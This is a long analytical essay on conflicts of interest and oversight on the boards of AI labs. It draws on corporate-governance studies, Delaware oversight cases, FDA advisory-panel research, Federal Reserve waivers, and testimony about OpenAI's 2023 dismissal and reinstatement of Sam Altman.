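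Adding outside directors improved performance at companies that were easy for an outsider to understand, and worsened it at those that were hard to understand. In a 2007 draft of the paper, which covered 2,897 companies, the researchers judged how hard a company was to understand by how many stock analysts followed it, how wrong their profit forecasts were, and how much those forecasts differed from one another.

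The draft reports that where information was hard to obtain, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of outsiders (a common measure of how much boards differ) was associated with a return on assets 2.2 percentage points lower. Where information was easy to obtain, the return was 1.6 points higher. Across all companies the effects roughly cancelled out, which may explain why earlier researchers had struggled to find any effect.

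Duchin and colleagues were interested in how much more insiders know than outsiders, which is different from how uncertain everyone is. At a lab, nobody may know whether a new model is dangerous until testing starts. Once the results come in, insiders know more than the directors, and how much more depends on how much the directors see and can understand. Zico Kolter, who works on machine learning, should find a test report much easier to question than a banker would.

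The study can't show whether outsiders make a company safer, because it measured success by profits and market value. A board that rightly held back a dangerous model might look like a failure by those measures, at least for the first few years.

### What directors' own trades reveal

The investor Warren Buffett has often argued that executives withhold information from independent directors. Ravina and Sapienza tested this idea in *What Do Independent Directors Know?* by looking at how well independent directors did when they bought shares in their own company. If these directors have no special knowledge of the company, the shares they buy should do no better than the market.

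Ravina and Sapienza compared trades that executives and independent directors at the same American companies reported to the regulator between 1986 and 2003. Over the 180 trading days after a purchase, executives beat the market by about 12% and independent directors by about 10%. The independent directors also sold profitably before bad news and before their companies corrected published accounts, so they seem to have known about some problems early.

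How much the independent directors knew depended on their company and their role. Members of the audit committee, which checks the accounts, earned 1.9 percentage points more than other independent directors at the same company. At companies that gave stockholders the fewest rights, executives beat the market by 21% and the independent directors fell further behind them. The gap disappeared at the best-governed companies. This fits the idea that regular access to the details helps, though audit committees may attract directors who were already better informed.

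These results are encouraging about outside directors in general, but they concern knowledge that moves a share price. A director can know that sales will beat forecasts without knowing that a factory is contaminated. Ravina and Sapienza also could study only the directors who traded, about half in an average year.

The study's method cannot work for directors who own no shares, the kind a hybrid lab most wants. The independent directors in the sample held a median of about $284,000 in company stock, which gave them a reason to study the company closely. Taking away the shares removes a conflict of interest, but it may also remove some of the motivation to read a 200-page test report. That loss may matter more for a director who joined for the prestige than for one who joined out of concern about AI safety.

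### One proposal at a time

Researchers rarely see what happens inside a boardroom, but *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) uses a year of uncensored minutes from each of 11 companies that the Israeli government wholly or partly owned. The minutes cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, with 2,459 decisions and updates.

The directors resembled a hybrid lab's disinterested outside directors. According to Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, they received $185 to $350 per meeting, and their reappointment did not depend on the company's results. The chief executive could not be a director but attended nearly every meeting.

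These boards disagreed with the chief executive, wholly or partly, in only 2.5% of their votes. On 99% of the items, they saw a single option. If the lab's four directors receive a paper with only one option, "release now, with extra monitoring", they can still say no, but they will have to think of the three-month delay themselves and defend it without supporting analysis.

The 2.5% figure doesn't prove that the directors were passive, because a sensible chief executive drops a proposal that the board would vote down. The directors asked for more information on 8% of items and took initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's proposal. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also found that the board had clearly forced out two of the four chief executives who left during the period, although public records didn't show this.

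Still, directors can ask for more information only if they notice that something is missing. Larger boards in the sample were more likely to ask and less likely to go along with the chief executive. Recusal shrinks the lab's board from seven people to four, so the board may lose some useful questions along with the conflicted votes. The sample has only 11 companies, so this is only a possibility. The minutes also omit private conversations between meetings, when a chief executive may have talked a director out of an objection.

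### Listeria at Blue Bell

In early 2015, listeria bacteria spread through the plants of Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest ice cream makers in the United States, and three people died in the outbreak. Blue Bell recalled all its products, stopped production at all its plants and laid off more than a third of its staff (*Marchand v. Barnhill*, Delaware Supreme Court, 2019).

A stockholder sued the directors for breaching their duty of loyalty. He relied on a rule named after *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case, under which directors act in bad faith if they make no real effort to set up and monitor a system for learning about serious problems. His claim did not depend on the directors having made money from the outbreak.

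The complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular process requiring managers to report on food safety and no schedule for discussing it, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth (2019). Managers allegedly knew about contamination and did not tell the board, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains.

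The trial court had dismissed the case, reasoning that Blue Bell did have food safety controls and that the stockholder was really complaining that they had worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2019. According to a commentary on JD Supra, a legal analysis website, complying with the food regulator's requirements did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety.

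The justices were deciding only whether the case could continue, so they assumed the stockholder's allegations were true and did not find that the directors had broken the law. The duty they described is also modest. The law firm Morris James' *Delaware Supreme Court Revives Fiduciary Duty Claims in Derivative Lawsuit* explains that a board has to try to set up a reasonable reporting system. A board that tries and fails will usually avoid liability.

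### Two crashes at Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Stockholders alleged that Boeing's board, like Blue Bell's, had no regular way of hearing about safety from managers. They also accused the directors of focusing too much on rapid production, according to a second commentary on JD Supra. Their allegations included the months between the crashes, when the directors already knew that one new aircraft had crashed.

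On 7 September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let the claim against Boeing's directors proceed, but not the one against its officers. It concluded that the stockholders had adequately alleged that most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. This was again an early ruling on whether the case could go ahead. The directors responded in *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification* that the court had only a "partial record" and that they were confident about what the full record would show. The parties settled for $237.5 million, so this was never tested at trial.

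Neither case turned on a director's conflict of interest, and on the stockholders' account a recusal rule would have achieved nothing at either company.

The rulings give directors of a Delaware AI lab a strong reason to set up regular safety reports, but they offer less protection than they may seem to. The justices in *Marchand* referred to a "compliance issue intrinsically critical to the company's business operation". Food and aircraft are subject to detailed safety law, but much of what an AI lab tests for is not. Delaware judges have also been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging ordinary business risks. A board with a safety committee and quarterly briefings would probably satisfy the rule even if the briefings left out the worst test result, unless the directors had ignored clear warnings. Any money recovered goes to the company, not to the people it harmed.

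### Which questions stay below the board?

The launch of a major new model is the safety question most likely to reach a lab's directors, because it is a specific, scheduled event and, at OpenAI, the SSC has a right to approve it. But even a launch can happen without the board knowing in advance. Helen Toner, who was an OpenAI director when ChatGPT was released in 2022, later said the board learned of the release from Twitter.

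Managers will probably make most of the decisions before a launch, including which dangers to test for and how long to test. Testers who spend two months trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model may succeed where a two-day test would fail, so the shorter test can make the model look safer. Somebody then has to judge whether the results cross one of the lab's risk thresholds. In the example, the evidence that the model gives "real help" to a weapon builder is ambiguous, and a manager who decides that it falls short of the threshold removes the reason for a delay before any director hears of it.

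Another likely gap is the lab's own use of a model. Staff may work with a new system for weeks before customers get it, and a rule about releases doesn't obviously cover that period. The model could already do damage then if it had access to the lab's computers.

After a launch, decisions become smaller and more frequent. An engineer may loosen a filter because it keeps blocking legitimate biology students, or a product team may let an existing model browse the web and run programs. Each change may be reasonable, and a board that meets a few times a year couldn't review them all. But together the changes can produce a system quite different from the one the directors approved.

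The people making these choices are often employees with shares or options, so they may have the same financial interest as a conflicted director. A recusal rule for directors doesn't apply to them. Even a chief executive who is recused from the board's vote on the release could have set the testing deadline months earlier as an ordinary part of the job.

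## What do public boards and expert panels show?

Members of public panels who have financial ties to companies tend to cast somewhat friendlier votes, but excluding those members' votes has seldom changed a result. Most of this evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs can go on sale. The FDA often asks committees of outside scientists for advice and publishes transcripts that record members' conflicts and votes. Like a lab's directors, committee members judge the safety of a product that a company wants to sell, but they can only advise and don't run the company.

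### Recounting the FDA's votes

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant disclosed a financial conflict, most often consulting work or an investment. Committee members recused themselves just 22 times, about 1% of their appearances, and the transcripts include a reason for only four of those recusals. One recused member, who had invented a competing product, presented at the public hearing during the same meeting.

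The FDA's rules automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 in an affected company, though the agency could admit people with smaller stakes. The director in the earlier example has $50 million at stake, 500 times that limit. Because the study covers only people with fairly modest interests, it is weak evidence of how someone like that director would vote.

At 43 meetings, FDA panels held a yes-or-no vote on a drug in which at least one voter had a conflict of interest. Researchers recounted the votes without the conflicted members, and none of the outcomes changed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, the study came from critics of the FDA, but the agency's supporters welcomed it as proof that the conflict rules were working.

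The recount reduced the margin in the drug's favour at 31 meetings and raised it at only eight. Part of that imbalance is arithmetic and not evidence of bias, because many of the votes were unanimous, and removing any two people from a 10–0 vote cuts the margin from ten to eight.

A better test compares members with and without conflicts at the same meeting. Those with any conflict were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug. The link was clearest for members with ties to a competitor, who might have been expected to oppose the drug. Only 11 meetings could be used to study ties to the drug's own maker, too few for a firm conclusion. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a conflict of any kind may be a sign of a friendly attitude towards industry. If so, recusing a member over one contract would do little about similar attitudes among the members who stay.

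In 2005, just after the study period, conflicted votes changed the outcome of a meeting on the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. If the conflicted members had stayed out, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. A lab's board could likewise go years without a close vote and then have one on its most dangerous model.

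Close votes still happen at the FDA. In July 2026, its staff raised internal concerns about conflicts of interest before a panel on peptides (short chains of amino acids), according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. The panel then narrowly backed broader use of four peptides despite little evidence that they were safe or effective, Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*.

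### What a recount misses

Recounting a vote without one member doesn't remove the effect of what that member said on the other votes. Suppose a ten-member committee would reject a drug by 5 votes to 4 if its cardiologist, a paid consultant to the maker, were absent. She attends and persuades three colleagues, so the committee approves the drug by 8 to 2. A recount without her vote still gives 7 to 2 in favour, even though her presence decided the outcome.

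Lurie and colleagues looked for this kind of influence by checking whether committees with a larger share of conflicted members were more favorable to the drug. They found no relationship, which is mildly reassuring, but with only 76 suitable meetings they could easily have missed a modest effect.

Companies can also influence a committee without any help from its members. Sponsors flew speakers to the public hearings 47 times, and at least 32 times a group that appeared to represent patients had taken money from an affected company. The committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined the advocacy groups these representatives belonged to. At some meetings, more than half of the representatives had connections to groups with active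 industry ties, according to RAPS's summary of the study. A lab that consults outside groups about a release could have the same problem if those groups depend on it for grants or early access to its models.

The FDA also decides whether to consult an advisory committee. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* reports that the agency usually followed its advisers between 2010 and 2021 but consulted them less often over time. When the two disagreed, the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval. OpenAI's SSC has more formal power than these committees, because its approval right is supposed to bind the company.

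### Which financial ties matter most?

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. This much larger sample made it possible to separate kinds of tie that Lurie and colleagues had too few votes to tell apart. Members whose only financial tie was to the drug's maker were more likely to vote in its favour, with an odds ratio of 1.49. If 60% of members without ties supported a drug, that ratio would imply support from about 69% of members with such a tie.

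The effect was far stronger for members who sat on an advisory board for the drug's maker but not for any competitor. Their odds ratio was 4.97, which would raise the same 60% to about 88%. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors voted much like members with no ties.

By analogy, a director whose only AI shares are in the lab itself is more worrying than one with shares in several competing labs. The advisory-board result also suggests that a working relationship can matter more than an ordinary financial interest, so a recusal rule based only on shares could miss the directors most likely to side with management. But the study can't show that the ties caused the votes, because drug companies may recruit advisers who already think well of their products.

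### The cost of excluding experts

Ideally, researchers would compare the same body's decisions with and without the conflicted member. A local planning board might allow this, since the same people decide many applications and a member with a property interest sits out only some of them. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a builder on the board might recuse mainly from large commercial projects, which could be harder to approve no matter who votes.

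The FDA evidence is a rougher comparison of committees before and after Congress passed an act that effectively excluded members with conflicting industry ties. According to *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019), the members' average expertise then fell sharply and the committees voted for approval more often. If the exclusion was meant to make the committees more cautious, it had the opposite effect.

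One explanation is that experts are better at spotting weaknesses in a company's evidence. In the same study, members' expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better than their financial ties did. However, the result comes from a before-and-after comparison, and the drugs under review may also have changed. More votes for approval also don't necessarily mean worse decisions. Still, the result suggests that if a lab recuses the only directors who understand a test, a release could become more likely.

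How often panels must give up expertise to stay independent depends on how many suitable people there are. In a study for the FDA, Eastern Research Group found that standing members with more expertise were more likely to have needed waivers, meaning permission to take part despite a conflict. But Lurie and colleagues found that seven of the 16 committees had conflict rates of 20% or less, so many fields did have unconflicted experts. Frontier AI probably has fewer such experts.

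Panels that write medical guidelines also have to decide which ties are serious enough to matter. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (2006) notes that few organisations had explicit rules for this. Some American research funders used thresholds for disclosure, such as owning 5% of a related company. A percentage threshold would work badly at a large lab because a valuable holding can be a tiny share of the company. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion, a $50 million holding is about 0.005%.

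### Bankers on the Federal Reserve's boards

The 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks have conflicts of interest built into their boards by law. They help supervise American banks and lent more than a trillion dollars during the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Local banks elect six of each Reserve Bank's nine directors, three to represent themselves and three to represent the public. The Federal Reserve Board in Washington appoints the other three, also to represent the public.

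The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the boards of the Federal Reserve Banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Its report, *Federal Reserve Bank Governance* (2011), identified at least 18 current and former directors with ties to institutions that had used the emergency lending programmes. But it found no evidence that the boards had helped decide who could borrow, or that institutions with ties to a director had received better terms.

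The main protection was that these decisions never reached the directors. Directors did not vote on the supervision of particular banks, and staff left out banks' names when briefing the boards. If an institution connected to a director applied to buy another bank, the Federal Reserve Board handled the application instead of the regional Bank. OpenAI's SSC works on a similar principle, but its separation from the PBC's board is much weaker.

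Directors' companies could still be involved in decisions that the directors themselves were kept out of. The New York Fed consulted General Electric, whose chief executive sat on its board, while designing a programme to support the market for short-term corporate debt. Officials told GAO that this did not count as taking part, because the director had no role in approving the programme, and that they consulted companies whether or not those companies had a director on the board. Their explanation is reasonable, since General Electric was one of the largest borrowers in that market. But a recused chief executive at an AI lab could use the same reasoning to justify answering the safety team's questions every day as a technical expert.

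### Stephen Friedman's waiver

Stephen Friedman chaired the New York Fed's board and was one of the directors appointed to represent the public. He was also a director, shareholder and former chairman of the investment bank Goldman Sachs. GAO does not name him, but American Banker's *GAO Fears Conflicts of Interest at Fed* identifies him from GAO's description. In September 2008 Goldman became a bank holding company, which put it under the Federal Reserve's supervision and made Friedman ineligible for his seat.

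In October the New York Fed asked the Federal Reserve Board for a waiver for Friedman, without consulting its full board. It cited the financial crisis and an existing vacancy on its board. Officials soon had another reason, because the New York Fed's president was about to become Treasury secretary and Friedman would lead the search for a successor. While the request was pending, Friedman acquired more Goldman shares through an automatic purchase plan, which neither the New York Fed nor the Federal Reserve Board knew about. He received the waiver in January 2009 and resigned in May.

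The New York Fed was probably right that replacing him would have been disruptive. But the rule was waived just as his conflict became most serious. The reason was that he was hard to replace, which is also the most likely reason for a waiver at an AI lab. GAO thought the secrecy around the waiver had added to public distrust.

The chief executive of Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, sat on the same board while his firm was failing. New York Fed officials worried that recusing him from meetings would not deal with the appearance of a conflict, and that a public resignation might speed up Lehman's collapse. He resigned before Lehman filed for bankruptcy. A lab with publicly traded shares could have a similar problem, because investors might infer from an unexpected recusal that a safety decision was coming.

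The reforms that followed relied mostly on permanent limits. In 2010 Congress stopped the directors who represent banks from helping to choose a Reserve Bank's president. The Federal Reserve Board gave directors 60 days to resign or sell a newly prohibited holding, and required them to recuse themselves from all their duties in the meantime. According to GAO's follow-up on its recommendations, the Board also adopted a procedure in which a Reserve Bank's directors vote on whether to request a waiver and the Board decides whether to grant it.

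The New York Fed barred bankers on its board from votes on hiring, dismissing or paying supervision staff. Recusal from a single decision would not prevent bankers from influencing supervisors through their jobs and pay. A lab could similarly bar directors and executives with large shareholdings from decisions about safety testers' pay and promotion.

### Does it help to admit a conflict?

Most conflicted members of the FDA's committees disclosed their interests and then took part. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed, in an experiment with jars of coins, that disclosure can make advice worse. A lab would therefore take a risk by relying on disclosure instead of recusal, as it might be tempted to do, especially if recusal would leave few or no directors to decide.

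They asked some students to estimate how much money was in each jar after seeing it briefly from about three feet away. Other students examined the jars closely and gave the estimators advice. Some of these advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. The jars held $18.16 on average. According to Cain's dissertation, the average suggestions were:

| What the adviser was paid for | Did the estimator know? | Average suggestion |
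|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | Yes | $16.48 |
| A high estimate | No | $20.16 |
| A high estimate | Yes | $24.16 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $3.32 more than they privately believed, and disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Listeners generally didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the bias.

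The effect on advisers has held up in some later studies but not all. Sunita Sah repeated a version of the experiment that used house prices and again found that disclosure made the advice more biased, but found little sign that it changed people's estimates. In her review of the research, *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah (2023) argues that the direction of the effect depends on professional norms. Disclosure improved advice where advisers thought clients should come first, and worsened it where self-interest was normal. So the same disclosure could make one lab's chief executive more careful and another's more insistent.

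Disclosure can also put pressure on the people who hear it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted conflicted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it. In one experiment Sah describes, advisers earned a reward if someone chose the worse of two lotteries. When the advisers kept quiet about the reward, 52% of people followed the bad advice, compared with 81% when the advisers disclosed it. Many felt uncomfortable about costing the adviser the money.

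The adviser's absence reduced the pressure. In another version, 88% of people followed the advice in front of the adviser, but only 50% stuck with it when they could reconsider after the adviser had left. This is some of the most direct evidence for making a conflicted director leave the room. It also suggests that if a board needs to hear from its chief executive first, the remaining directors could wait until the chief executive has left, then discuss the matter afresh before deciding.

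These were mostly small bets between strangers. Experienced directors may find it easier to reject advice, or harder if they have to keep working with the adviser. Disclosure can also have almost no effect. When the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, wrote to patients about their doctors' financial ties to industry, more than half learned of the ties, but their trust in the doctors did not change measurably. Sah thinks one reason may be that finding another doctor is difficult. Deck and Tracy likewise suggest in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients, but a lab's board has only one chief executive to listen to.

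### What a lab's board would have to publish

Lurie and colleagues could count conflicts because FDA officials read them aloud at public meetings. They still had to rely on what members chose to report, because the FDA refused their request for the underlying forms. Outsiders could not do a similar count for an AI lab, because boards meet in private and labs do not normally publish how each director voted on a model or who recused themselves.

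At the FDA and the Federal Reserve, someone outside the panel or board also judges its members' conflicts. FDA staff review committee members' financial disclosures before a meeting and can let a conflicted member take part if the need for their expertise outweighs the conflict, as GAO explained in March 2026. The Federal Reserve Board decides whether to grant conflict waivers to regional directors. At OpenAI, by contrast, the PBC's board judges its own members' independence.

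Going public would help a little, because companies on the New York Stock Exchange must tell shareholders within four business days if they waive their code of conduct for a director. But a board needs no waiver if it decides that a director's shares are not a conflict, so the decision that matters most for a safety vote could stay private.

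## What did OpenAI's 2023 crisis show about a board without stakes?

The crisis showed that directors without shares can remove a lab's chief executive, but that their decision may be reversed within a week. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The staff and investors who pushed for his return had no votes on the board, so no recusal rule applied to them.

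The 2023 crisis tested all five conditions at once, although firing a chief executive is a much bigger step than holding back a model for three months, and a delay would probably meet less resistance. Much of the sworn evidence about the crisis comes from *Musk v. Altman*, an April and May 2026 trial in Oakland, California, in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused its leaders of betraying the charity he had helped to fund. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, an advisory jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted that verdict. The court therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI's governance was adequate.

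### Six directors, four signatures

The board had three insiders and three outsiders:

| Director | Main role in 2023 | Known interests | Signed the dismissal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | No direct shares, but an indirect stake through an investor | No |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president and the board's chair | Shares worth almost $30 billion by May 2026 | No |
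| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | Shares worth about $4 billion | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | No shares, but Quora bought OpenAI's models and ran a competing chatbot | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | No shares | Yes |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | No shares | Yes |

When OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal, it stated that its independent directors held no equity. Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Brockman gave the value of his stake in court. Sutskever's lawyer told him not to put a figure on his. Heath, in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, estimates it from a text exchange during the crisis, in which OpenAI's chief operating officer valued the employees' equity at $25 billion without Sutskever's shares and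 $29 billion with them.

In 2019 OpenAI had promised that only a minority of directors would hold stakes. Two of the six directors held shares, which was within that limit. But Altman confirmed in court that he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator, a startup investor he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). If that counted, half the board had a stake.

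Field, in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, reports that the four directors signed Altman's dismissal on 16 November. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the outside directors' request and sent it only to them, using a form of disappearing email. He testified in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." Altman, who had the most to lose, stayed out of the process, as the third condition requires, but only because nobody told him about it.

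The board's decision to fire Altman was formally valid. Boards can hire and fire chief executives, four votes out of six are a majority, and investors had no right to block the decision. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale, the law firm that later investigated, found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

A strict recusal rule, meant to limit the influence of money, could have kept Altman in his job by excluding Sutskever's vote. Sutskever may have been OpenAI's largest individual shareholder, and a broad reading of the 2019 voting rule would have barred him from voting. Yet he voted to remove Altman, which put his own wealth at risk, and he had supplied much of the evidence. Without him, three votes for removal would have remained. Under Delaware's default rules, three votes are enough if four or five directors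 attend, but not if all six do.

The timing also depended on who happened to be on the board. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it impossible until several departures left a majority who were "not obviously friendly with Sam". The directors had failed to agree on replacements. Toner testified that they discussed adding an AI safety expert, with Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in 2026, among the names. She said Altman generally proposed people with backgrounds in commercial startups and contributed to the deadlock.

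### What the directors knew

The board's public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. McCauley later confirmed six more specific reasons under oath, as Heath recounts. Three concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a body that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review risky models before release:

- Altman had said that this body had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, a statement that McCauley confirmed was a factor in the dismissal.
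- He had not disclosed a test release of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without its review.
- He had wrongly said that OpenAI's legal department considered a review of GPT-4 Turbo unnecessary.

The others were his failure to tell the board about ChatGPT before its launch, his slowness over the safety expert, and a false report that McCauley wanted Toner off the board.

WilmerHale nevertheless found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. Toner had likewise told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the issue was trust, according to Fortune (2023). Even if the directors did not think any particular model was dangerous, they could have worried that they would not find out if one was. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure relied on its leaders to keep the board informed, and that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling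 us", as Piedmont Exedra reports.

The most direct evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. According to Peters in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the review.

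The safeguard seems to have worked because one executive called or sent a message, which she could easily have skipped. But three senior people gave inconsistent accounts of whether the review took place, which is troubling for a simple factual question about a major release. Toner testified that GPT-4 Turbo came out without the review, according to Local News Matters, and Sutskever, whose memo covered the episode, said he did not know whether it had happened.

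Altman denied the charge of dishonesty, telling the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and speaking of misunderstandings. OpenAI's position, as its chair Bret Taylor put it in 2024, was that the crisis was "simply a breakdown in trust" (OODA Loop, 2024). Zico Kolter, who joined the board after the crisis, testified that he had not seen OpenAI put profit before safety.

The directors had also missed a possible conflict of interest. The OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, invested in other young companies. Toner testified that founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked. He emailed the board to find out and learned from the replies that Altman owned it. It bothered Toner that Altman had not disclosed this while serving as a supposedly independent director.

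Altman answered in court that he had never received any money from the fund. According to Lopatto and Field, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, he said he had held the position temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity and anyone else would have faced tax problems. If so, the fund gave him little reason to rush out a model. But directors can't judge whether an interest is harmless if they don't know about it, and OpenAI's directors learned of this one through a chance conversation. Musk's lawyers also questioned Altman about his stakes in OpenAI's suppliers.

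### Pressure from people without votes

The board at first stood by its decision, as it declared on Sunday, and it soon chose an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's entire staff, and more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal four days earlier, also signed.

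Many of these employees had a lot of money at stake. The $25 billion estimate of their equity averages about $33 million across 750 people, though holdings were surely very uneven and some may have belonged to former staff. Press reports had also described a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. A collapse would have threatened that sale just as many employees were hoping to turn their shares into cash.

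Money was probably not the whole explanation. The letter accused the board of undermining OpenAI's mission, and people who had spent years building the company had other reasons to want it to survive. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his equity that weekend and changed sides because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed". We can't tell from the evidence how much greed, loyalty or fear motivated the signatories, but the board faced the same threat whatever their motives.

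Microsoft's job offer to OpenAI's employees may have mattered more than the $10 billion it had agreed to invest earlier that year or the computing power it supplied. Quitting in protest normally means giving up a salary, but these employees could expect jobs at Microsoft, where they would keep working together under Altman. The messages about the cost of their equity suggest that Altman's allies were also considering how to compensate them for lost shares.

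The offer also weakened the safety argument for holding firm. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She was right in principle, because a charity devoted to safe AI might do more good by closing a dangerous lab than by keeping it open. But the researchers would have gone on building models at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's board had no authority, so a director who cared only about safety could reasonably have given in.

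Sutskever testified that the directors also held a call that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea and remembered the others as more supportive, but practical obstacles ended the talks almost immediately. Directors without shares can still face questions about their loyalties. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president. The connection is distant and doesn't show that Toner favoured a competitor.

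Altman's return also changed who would judge the dispute. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, as Altman and Taylor told staff in November 2023. Taylor and Summers then oversaw WilmerHale's investigation. McCauley testified that she had doubted Taylor's impartiality because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director and, as she recalled, Taylor himself had mentioned their many connections. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, so outsiders can't check how the investigators weighed the evidence.

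### Was the board simply unprepared?

Another explanation for the reversal is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, warning key stakeholders or letting Altman respond. They had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever, who had helped plan the dismissal, agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

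Sutskever's own memo supports the criticism. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and several of its allegations were second-hand. Sutskever had not asked Kwon about the disputed legal advice or spoken to other people named in the document. "It didn't occur to me," he testified. He suggested in the memo that the directors interview certain colleagues, but he did not know whether they had. The allegations may well have been true, but the board was poorly placed to defend them once Altman's supporters started asking questions.

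The board also communicated very little. Brockman testified that he learned of his removal from the board in an eight-minute call and was given no reason, according to Lopatto. Altman said he had warned the directors that announcing his dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos. At one point, executives told the directors that the whole executive team would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes.

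Murati's behaviour made the silence worse. She had provided much of the evidence, but Toner testified that Murati would not tell her team this, and wanted the board to make the decision legitimate before she would stay on as interim chief executive. Toner thought Murati didn't realise she could have supplied that legitimacy herself. Murati criticised the dismissal and testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She and Sutskever now run their own AI companies, so neither is a neutral witness.

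Poor preparation probably made a difficult decision hopeless. The directors might have kept some of the staff on their side if they had had a committed successor and a detailed account of the safety reviews. But better preparation would have meant telling more people, and Sutskever feared that Altman would then stop the process. Secrecy kept Altman from interfering, but it also prevented the directors from testing their evidence and finding allies. Even a good explanation would not have removed Microsoft's offer or the employees' interest in their shares.

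A board that delays a model has an easier task in this respect, because it can show staff the test results and doesn't have to persuade them to accept a new leader. It would still need to prepare its reasons before the announcement, and the people most likely to object may be the ones running the tests.

### Should Adam D'Angelo have stepped aside?

Seven months before the dismissal, OpenAI's leaders had tried to get one of its critics, D'Angelo, off the board. His company, Quora, had launched a chatbot called Poe, which gave users access to models from OpenAI and other companies. Brockman testified that he supported removing D'Angelo, or at least partially recusing him, because Poe competed with ChatGPT, according to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*.

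Toner gave a less flattering account of the episode. She testified that the board had discussed conflicts at length and agreed that a director should not be closely involved with a company training advanced models to compete with OpenAI's. Quora used other companies' models and did not train its own. When Altman emailed the board in April 2023 to say that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large, she objected that it did not meet the agreed test. Brockman then offered another reason, that having a customer on the board made communication inside OpenAI difficult.

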